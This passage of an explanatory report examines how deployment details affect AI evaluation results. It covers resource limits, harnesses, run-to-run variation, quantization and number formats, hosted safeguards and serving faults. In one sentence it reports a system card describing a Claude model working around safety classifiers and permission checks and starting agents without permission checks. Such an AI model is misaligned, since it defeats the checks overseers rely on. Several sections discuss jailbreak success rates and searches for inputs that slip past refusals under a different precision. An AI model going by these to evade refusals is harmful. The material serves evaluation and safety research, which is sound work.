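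Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the reserved amount of computing resources and the hard limit for each task. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic considers a hard limit of 3x the reserved amount reasonable.

### Which failures count

Evaluators also disagree about how to score attempts that end in an infrastructure error. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the agent, whatever the cause, because dropping failed attempts can inflate a score. In their breakdown of failures, Buchanan and colleagues exclude attempts that ended in an infrastructure error, about 27% of those they started with. If infrastructure errors ended 27% of an agent's attempts and it passed 60% of the rest, it would score 60% with the interrupted attempts excluded and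 about 44% with them counted as failures.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, excludes runs interrupted by an API failure or a cancelled machine but keeps those in which the agent used too much memory. This seems fair, since managing memory is part of the work. But Anthropic's results show that whether an agent uses "too much" depends partly on the limit the evaluator chose, so the rule makes sense only if the evaluator also states that limit. *Accelerate Bench* states that it limits each run to four or eight processor cores, 4 to 32 GiB of memory and eight hours.

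### How Terminal-Bench changed its limits

Terminal-Bench 2.1, from May 2026, corrected 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, including eight whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan and colleagues, who led the revision, raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests needed. They otherwise stayed close to the original limits because they regarded limited resources as part of a task's difficulty.

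Version 4.0, released in August 2026, largely abandoned that idea. Terminal-Bench's maintainers followed Anthropic's method: they ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. The maintainers also increased processor and memory allowances. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) explains that agents had been failing some version 3.0 tasks for lack of resources rather than ability. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration experiments. Anthropic's models compete on the leaderboard, but the more generous limits apply to every entrant.

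Calibrating the agent's machine does not remove limits on the model's side. The leading models now rarely or never run out of time, and most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5, a partial exception, used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes hit both the time limit and the output limit. A setting that allows it 128,000 output tokens might have helped, but the maintainers had not switched it on.

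The looser limits make version 4.0 a better measure of what an agent can eventually do, but a worse measure of how it would perform on a small machine for a user who wants results quickly. The maintainers treat any change to an agent's resources as a new major version, so agents tested on an earlier version need to be tested again. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not comparable, even on tasks whose instructions stayed the same.

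### Variation between identical runs

Agent scores also vary between runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked problems. Each of the 12 configurations was run ten times, which produced 60,000 trajectories, or complete records of an attempt. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

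Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. In one example, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

The upper end of that range equals Anthropic's six-point gap, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the best and worst of ten runs lie about three standard deviations apart by chance alone. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in this study, two single runs differ by more than about 4.2 points only one time in 20. A six-point gap between two single runs of SWE-bench Verified would be unusual. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so its scores probably vary more than twice as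 much from run to run. Anthropic must have averaged several runs per setting to reach p < 0.01.

Repeated runs reduce this kind of noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\Delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each agent, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single run. With $\sigma = 1.5$, this means four runs for a three-point difference, nine for two points and 36 for one. The models in the study solved between roughly 16% and 64% of the problems. Scores close to 0% or 100% have less room to vary, so the leading models of late 2026 may need fewer runs on this benchmark.

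Repeating a test does not remove a systematic shift in scores, such as one caused by a laboratory's larger machines. Anthropic therefore advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points on agent leaderboards unless the configurations are documented and match.

### When the harness changes the result

In the same 60,000 trajectories, the choice of harness had a much larger effect, though Bjarnason and colleagues were not mainly studying it. At its recommended temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems in a minimal harness and 34.9% in the R2E-Gym harness. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, solved 31.4% in the minimal harness and 34.4% in R2E-Gym. Devstral-2 therefore looks about twice as capable as DeepSWE-preview in the minimal harness but about equal to it in R2E-Gym.

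Gupta and colleagues found that models differ in how they use tools. GPT models tend to edit files with a special patch format, and Grok had trouble when file listings included line numbers. A prompt asking for at least 50 tool calls helped Claude, but it led Gemini and Grok to make empty calls to reach the target. With a few such adjustments, one harness matched or beat the developers' published scores in 61 of 66 comparisons. A common harness can therefore do well with many companies' models, but only after someone adapts it to each model family.

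### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, originally tested every model with the same deliberately plain harness.

OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and use compaction, which summarises a long history instead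 of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it select which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives scores on a set of unpublished games.

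| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

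The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best results with each harness, and they come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, but the difference between the harnesses is far too large and consistent to be noise.

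Astra's score of 62.7% shows how it compares with other models when all of them have the same plain interface and must decide for themselves what to write down. The corresponding score for GPT-5.6 Sol is 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which credited Astra with an improvement that came partly from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects that comparison and acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage had made it.

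The score of 99.9% measures what Astra can do with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these features because ChatGPT and its coding product Codex use them. The company benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know what those products can do. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it.

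As with tool-calling formats, a single interface favours some models. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning will probably lose more when the harness discards that reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness avoids this handicap, but comparisons between companies then partly measure their context-management software. It also leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher than Astra. The lower Standard score still matters to some customers, because software that calls Astra without retaining its reasoning may perform closer to that score than to the one OpenAI advertises.

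## How refusals and other safety behaviour vary with deployment

Changing the deployment stack can change which requests a model refuses without lowering its scores in mathematics or programming. Capability tests can miss this difference because they contain hardly any requests that a model should refuse.

Safety tests check whether a model answers harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Many tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The attack success rate is the share of these prompts that work.

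Refusals are more sensitive to small numerical changes than most answers. Two runs of a mathematics problem can use different words and still reach the same number, but Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites research showing that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. When two candidates for one of those tokens are nearly tied, a small numerical change can decide whether the user gets an answer.

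Average refusal rates also hide rare failures. Suppose one endpoint answers 1 in 1,000 harmful requests and another answers 5 in 1,000. Their refusal rates are 99.9% and 99.5%, but over a million harmful requests the second gives 4,000 more harmful answers. A test of 500 requests has a 61% chance of finding no failures on the first and an 8% chance of finding none on the second.

Some failures are even rarer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents without permission checks. Anthropic found them in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Even at a rate of 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of producing at least one such case.

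### Jailbreaks on different inference engines

Pape and colleagues ran a small safety test alongside their comparison of inference engines. They tested two models with prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreak tests. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, the attack success rate was 51.8% on vLLM and differed by up to 8.9 percentage points between engines.

The 8.9-point gap is less certain than it looks. Pape and colleagues averaged over 12 seeds, and the rate on vLLM varied by ±1.1 points between seeds. That variation does not include the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and their account of the test does not give the number of prompts or the method of judging success. If they used JailbreakBench's standard set of 100 harmful requests, the gap is about nine requests. If 25 of those requests had changed outcome between two engines, the standard error of the net change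 would be about five requests, and a gap of nine between the best and worst of six engines could easily be chance.

They also do not say whether they corrected the engine defaults for this test, and their experiments with the defaults covered only GSM8K and GPQA. Ollama's repetition penalty and extra token, which greatly lowered this model's mathematics scores, may therefore explain part of the gap. The result still matters to people who run the engines with their default settings, but it does not show that rounding alone can move an attack success rate by nine points.

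The other model, Llama 3.1 8B, consistently resisted the jailbreaks, with an attack success rate of 2% on vLLM. But it lost about ten points on GSM8K when run on Ollama. So a drop in capability doesn't necessarily come with a drop in safety either.

### What quantization does to refusals

Studies of how compression affects model safety have given mixed results. According to the review in *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that compression could weaken or strengthen refusal, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. The review also describes a 2025 audit of 66 quantized models, in which Kharinaev and colleagues found that no quantization method was consistently the safest.

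*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined operators' common shortcut of assuming that a compressed model is still safe if it still writes well. The study compared 45 compressed copies of six models with their less compressed baselines. The models had 1 to 7 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. Most copies used GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, whose labels run from Q8 (about eight bits per weight) down to Q2. Another 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample data to choose 4-bit values.

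In nine copies, the refusal rate fell by at least ten points, while text quality, measured by BERTScore, fell by no more than two points. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
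| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies appear in the table. Two more, both copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The two that passed Kadadekar's checks were apparently copies of Qwen2.5 7B.

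The milder GGUF formats left refusals almost unchanged. Refusal rates changed by at most 2.73 points in copies at Q4_K_M or above, based on answers judged by the language model Gemma 3 12B. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after further checks, and treats Q5_K_M as a cautious lower limit that still needs a safety test.

The size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. The table gives a loss of 68 points for one GPTQ copy, but the judge's largest change for any GPTQ copy was 51 points. For Q3_K_S, the judge's largest change was 8.18 points, so the Q3_K_S copy in the table would not have met the ten-point threshold on the judge's labels. For a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral 7B, the judge differed by 65 points from a program that searches for typical refusal phrases. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 91.1% of the refusal items, and Kadadekar reports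 that every copy classed as dangerous remained so under the second judge's labels. No human checked the labels.

Compression is unlikely to make a model better, so the gains of eight points for Llama 3.2 1B suggest that BERTScore is also a poor measure of quality. A harder capability test might have exposed the damage. Kadadekar's strongest-sounding finding is that, for all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. But if quality and safety were unrelated, all six models would agree in direction only one time in 32, so this is weak evidence that the relationship truly reverses between models. It is still a good reason not to infer safety from quality.

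Kaya ran a more tightly controlled study of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each compressed copy answered the same prompts as the BF16 original, and Kaya registered the main tests before collecting the data. One was a stress test of 562 harmful requests under conditions that make refusal harder than usual. The other used 400 jailbreak prompts based on tactics real users have tried. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts each model complied with.

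| Copy | Qwen2.5 3B, stress test | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| 4-bit, default method | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | Faulty copy, excluded | −5.2 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

No change smaller than three points is clearly different from zero. The default 4-bit copy of Llama complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the copy complied on 13. The net change of 41 prompts has a standard error of about eight, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

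However, the 4-bit Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were phrased like jailbreaks, so it was not simply safer. The results also depended on the test. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 complied more often in the stress test but showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts, while the 4-bit Llama changed on the jailbreak prompts but showed no clear change in the stress test. The third model, Qwen3 4B, showed no significant change on either. An evaluator who ran one test on one model could have concluded that 4-bit quantization makes models safer, makes them less safe or has no effect.

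As with accuracy, individual responses can change even when the overall refusal rate is stable. In the stress test, the judge's verdict changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts when Kaya switched from BF16 to 8 bits, although the overall rates barely moved. Q4_K_M changed 15.8% of verdicts for Qwen2.5 and 11.5% for Llama, again with no clear overall shift. Anyone who needs to know whether a model refuses a particular request has to test that request on the deployed copy.

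The size of the Qwen2.5 result is uncertain because the judge's labels differ from Kaya's. The increase is 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 9.8) using the judge's labels and 19.4 points (6.0 to 33.4) using Kaya's. The study cut replies off at 128 tokens, and the judge and Kaya often disagreed about replies that had begun to comply but had not yet given anything harmful. Kaya was the only human annotator, and the judge was itself a 4-bit model. Both sets of labels still show an increase.

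*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that even generic disturbances, such as noise or hardware faults, may degrade a model's safety behaviour. Kaya tested a related idea by adding random errors to the weights, as large as the rounding errors of 4-bit quantization. Across six random versions of each model, compliance changed by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, but the changes for individual Llama versions ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Random errors of this size can therefore shift refusal noticeably in either direction, and the effect of a particular 4-bit copy depends on its specific errors.

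Kaya also halved Llama's 4-bit rounding errors. The resulting copy assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the original, so it would probably have passed a routine quality check, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower.

The two studies got different results for the same model, Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused over 20 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no clear change, and Kaya's GPTQ copy complied with fewer jailbreak prompts. The studies used different prompts and different software to make the copies. A safety result for one "4-bit Llama" is therefore weak evidence about another. Both studies found only small changes with Q4_K_M, but Kaya found nothing that would predict which copies shift. Neither study included a model as large as those commercial providers usually host.

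Developers can also use quantization to restore safety behaviour that a model lost during fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). *Q-realign* (2026) presents a method that does this by adjusting the quantization step. The method took less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one consumer graphics card. The quantized model could be safer than the unquantized model it came from.

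### Requests refused in one number format and answered in another

Small changes in precision can affect refusals even without heavy compression. In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in pairs of number formats and searched for inputs that a model refused in one format but answered in the other. Their main experiment used 50 harmful requests and four models of about 7 billion parameters (Guanaco, Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna), all with greedy decoding.

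For an average of 84.0% of the requests, the search found an input that the model refused in BF16 and answered in FP16. The rate ranged from 68% (Llama 2) to 96% (Mistral). Between two whole-number formats, INT16 and INT8, the average was 99.5%. Two copies of a model loaded in the same format gave identical outputs, so the differences came from the number format.

These percentages measure how often a determined search succeeds, and ordinary users would see such disagreements far less often. When Wang and colleagues searched without aiming at disagreements or jailbreaks, they found them for 2% to 8% of requests with Vicuna and for none with Llama 2. They remark that a change of precision alone can get over two-thirds of harmful requests past a model's safety training, but this is misleading because the requests also had to be specially altered. They also judged each reply by its first sentence,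 so a reply could count as an answer without containing anything harmful.

Wang and colleagues treat BF16 as the more precise format, although FP16 rounds more finely. With a shorter search, they found inputs that models answered only in FP16 for 62% to 92% of requests, and inputs that models answered only in BF16 for 52% to 72%. For Llama 2, the BF16-only inputs were slightly easier to find. The experiment does not show that one format is safer. A model that passes every test in one format can still fail on some inputs in the other, so adversarial tests need to run in the format that users will get.

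Researchers have also shown that a model can be made to behave harmfully on some platforms but not others, so passing a safety test on one platform does not establish that it would pass on another.

### Safeguards around the model

So far the differences have come from the model's own responses. A hosted service usually adds safeguards, which can change without any change to the weights. Suppose a model on its own would answer a share $m$ of harmful requests, and the safeguards stop a share $b$ of those answers. The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is then

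$$h = m(1-b)$$

If the model would answer 10% of harmful requests and the safeguards stop 90% of those answers, users get harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests ($h$ = 1%). If quantization raises the rate at which the model would answer to 16%, $h$ rises to 1.6%. If the operator instead switches the safeguards off, $h$ rises to 10%. An outside evaluator who sees only $h$ cannot tell a cautious model with weak safeguards from a compliant model with strong ones. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the same weights elsewhere.

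Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, so one model's refusal rate in those areas does not predict the other's.

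Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to learn what the underlying model can do and Fable 5.1 to learn what the public gets, and the system card states which one it used for each evaluation. This division is sensible because a test behind the safeguards could underestimate a dangerous capability, while a test without them could overestimate the risk from the public service. The card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having no safeguards and in others as having more permissive ones, so the version Anthropic tested may not be exactly the one that vetted customers use. Anthropic also had some outside evaluators test versions without harmlessness training. Those versions differ in the model itself, so their results can't be attributed to the safeguards around it.

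In Anthropic's standard tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, includes safety instructions in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and these improved the model's responses both to single requests and in longer conversations. A company that builds a product on the API with its own system prompt doesn't automatically get that improvement.

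Safeguards can send a query to another model instead of blocking the answer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent some queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these were certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

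That average covers all users, and a test in one of the affected subjects could trigger the safeguards much more often. Suppose a biology test has 100 questions, Fable 5 would answer 90% of them correctly, and Opus 4.8 would answer 70%. If the service sends 60 typical questions to Opus 4.8, the expected score is

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 78\%$$

A score of 78% is accurate for the service as a whole, but too low for Fable 5 and too high for Opus 4.8. An evaluator who counts only explicit refusals would also miss the effect, because every question got an answer. To score each model separately, the evaluator has to record which model answered each question.

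The balance between the two kinds of error can also change between releases. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards catch fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic accepted more false alarms because the model's cyber capabilities had grown. At the same time, it allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities. A change in the refusal rate on a cybersecurity test could therefore come from a new policy even if the model's own behaviour had stayed the same.

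Safeguards, like engines and chips, can change without a change of name, which makes older results out of date. Anthropic revised its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after changing a safeguard on the development of frontier language models. The new version passes requests to an Opus model. Anthropic removed a footnote about how models behaved with the previous version because it no longer applied.

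By running the downloaded weights, an evaluator can test an open-weight model without any filters or hidden instructions the host adds. The downloaded copy may answer requests that the hosted version refuses, but the difference could also come from the host using another engine, precision or chat template. To isolate the effect of the filters, the evaluator can repeat the test on the hosted endpoint with them switched off, if the host allows it.

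## How to detect that two deployments differ

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints, and began investigating only in late August. It found three separate but overlapping faults in the deployment stack that its own evaluations had missed (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025).

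Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, and the company aims to give users answers of the same quality whichever chip handles the request.

### A routing error, corrupted output and a compiler fault

The routing error began on 5 August. Some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4, about 0.8% of the model's total, went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among servers sent many more to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The postmortem does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers.

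The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One user could get bad responses for an entire conversation while another noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. The rate per request could still have been low, because agents send many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted.

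The corrupted output came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. An optimization occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The compiler fault dates back to at least December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. Claude normally chooses among the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 99%, so the sampling code has to rank the tokens. Engineers later traced the problem to mismatched precision. The model calculated probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some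 operations to FP32 to save time. Two operations could then give different results for which token was the most likely, and that token was dropped from the list of candidates.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most likely tokens quickly and should make mistakes only among the unlikely ones. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong tokens, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Switching on debugging tools could also change whether it failed. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change on both.

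Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved some calculations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. It warns that the fix may slightly change which tokens fall within the threshold. A repaired deployment can therefore differ a little from the deployment before the fault.

Before releasing changes, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand and tried the changes on small groups of users, but none of this revealed the decline. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the mistake doesn't affect the final score. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The company also admits it relied too much on noisy evaluations. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it promised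 to run evaluations continuously on the servers that handle real traffic.

### Why a rare fault barely moves an average

Suppose a model normally answers 70% of questions correctly, and a fault lowers this by 50 points on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by only 0.4 points. The formula given earlier for the number of agent runs also works for single questions if $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the normal accuracy, replaces $\sigma^2$:

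$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent questions that each deployment has to answer.

| Share of requests affected | Drop in the average (points) | Questions needed on each deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.4 | 206,000 |
| 16% | 8 | 515 |
| 100% | 50 | 13 |

The number of questions needed to detect an error grows with the inverse square of the share of requests it affects. The routing error became 20 times as common between early August and its worst hour, so detecting it would have taken about 1/400 as many questions. At the early August rate, the test would need over 1,000 times as many questions as GPQA-Diamond has.

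The 50-point loss is an assumption, since Anthropic has not published the figure for misrouted requests. If the loss was only 25 points, all these numbers would be four times as large. The questions must also be independent. With sticky routing, every step of an agent's task may go to the same faulty server, so 50 steps of one task contain much less information than 50 separate questions.

Looking for a particular symptom takes far fewer requests than looking for a lower average score. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and always puts Thai words into the English answers, which a healthy deployment never does. An evaluator who sends 373 requests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such answer. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. Such a check catches only symptoms that somebody has anticipated, and it would miss a wrong answer in fluent English.

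An operator can also avoid the dilution by testing each group of servers separately. The last row of the table applies to a test that runs entirely on the faulty servers. The formula is rough for such small numbers, but a few dozen questions would be enough to detect a 50-point drop. Outside evaluators usually cannot choose which server answers them.

### How OpenAI tested its hardware

OpenAI tested its servers this way a month after Anthropic's postmortem. Users had complained that Codex, its programming agent, was getting worse. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team reports that it found several small faults but no single large one.

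OpenAI's team ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight performance problems on some of the older machines. It also used statistical models to test whether the hardware, server cluster, software version or other details of each request explained which users kept using Codex from hour to hour. The results gave some support to the hardware finding, and OpenAI removed the older hardware from service.

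The account is not good evidence that old chips in general make models worse. It doesn't include which chips were involved or how large the effect was. The team also examined many possible causes at once, which will usually turn up some small differences by chance. Still, removing a few machines is easy enough to be a reasonable precaution even on weak evidence.

Another fault, in Codex's version of constrained decoding, made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Tibo estimates that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if it had lowered scores by 50 points in those sessions, an evaluator would have needed about 2.1 million questions on each deployment to detect it from average scores. User reports were more useful. The team had changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that produced it.

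The team also compared the raw token IDs that reached the engine across several months of software versions. It found two extra newline characters around the tool description and concluded after further analysis that they were harmless. Comparing tokens involves no sampling noise, so it can detect any change in the prompt, however small.

### Faults that a test never triggers

A larger sample does not help if the test never creates the conditions that trigger the fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three changes to the product around the model. The company says its API was not affected, so anyone testing the model through the API would have found nothing wrong.

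- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It restored the higher default on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it began to delete the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The deletion should have happened once, when the user came back. Because of a programming error it then happened on every turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic corrected this on 10 April.
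- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words. It removed the instruction four days later.

An automated benchmark that runs without a break would have missed the deleted reasoning at any sample size, because it never leaves a session idle for an hour. Anthropic's staff missed it partly because two unrelated internal experiments made it hard to reproduce. The company now plans to have more employees use the same version as the public, as OpenAI did during the Codex investigation.

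The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. If the drop was three percentage points from a score of about 70%, detecting it reliably takes about 3,700 questions on each deployment, by the formula above. Many benchmarks are smaller than that, so passing them is weak evidence that a change is harmless.

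### No significant difference does not mean equal

Suppose two deployments score 70% and 68%, each on a different set of 250 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 ± 8 percentage points, so the first deployment could plausibly be 10 points better or 6 points worse. The difference is not statistically significant, but the true gap could still be large enough to matter to almost anyone.

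To show that two deployments are practically the same, an evaluator has to choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that the evaluator has decided in advance to treat as unimportant. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and to accept equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the second deployment is too much worse, and the other whether it is too much better.) If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of success takes about

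$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645+1.28)^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

questions on each deployment, where $m$ is the margin. For an accuracy of 70% and a margin of three points, this comes to about 4,000. If the deployments really differ by one point, which is well within the margin, the number rises to about 6,500. With 250 questions each, the 90% interval extends almost seven points in both directions, so the test could not have shown equivalence within three points even if the scores had been identical.

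Some evaluators care about a difference in only one direction. A customer may want to know that a cheaper endpoint is no more than three points worse. Checking this takes about 2,900 questions per endpoint. Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability worry instead about a deployment that scores higher than the tested one, because it may be less safe.

The Endpoint Accuracy Index from Artificial Analysis puts an endpoint at parity if its 95% interval includes the reference score. This rule tests for a difference and sets no equivalence margin. If one endpoint scored 95% of the reference with an interval from 89% to 101%, and another scored 98% with an interval from 97% to 99%, the rule would put the first at parity and mark the second as significantly different, although the second is closer to the reference and measured much more precisely. With a margin of five percentage points, only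 the second would pass an equivalence test.

The rule therefore favours endpoints with noisy results. Fewer repeats also widen the interval. For a single average, the index's method multiplies the standard error by 4.3 with three runs, as in the tool-calling test, and by 2.3 with ten. The company carefully describes these endpoints as "not statistically distinguishable" from the reference, and it publishes the score and interval for each one, so readers can apply their own margin.

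Anthropic's postmortem mentions "strict equivalence standards" for its three kinds of chip but does not state what they are. Because it gives no margin for acceptable differences, an outsider cannot tell whether a half-point difference in score between TPUs and GPUs would have violated the standards.

### Comparing answers question by question

Giving both deployments the same questions makes a comparison much more precise, because hard questions lower both scores and that effect cancels out of the difference. Suppose the scores of 70% and 68% come from the same 250 questions, and only the first deployment answered 15 of them correctly, while only the second answered another 10 correctly. The method used earlier to compare engines gives a standard error of about five questions, or 2 points, for the net difference, so the interval shrinks from 2 ± 8 points to about 2 ± 4.

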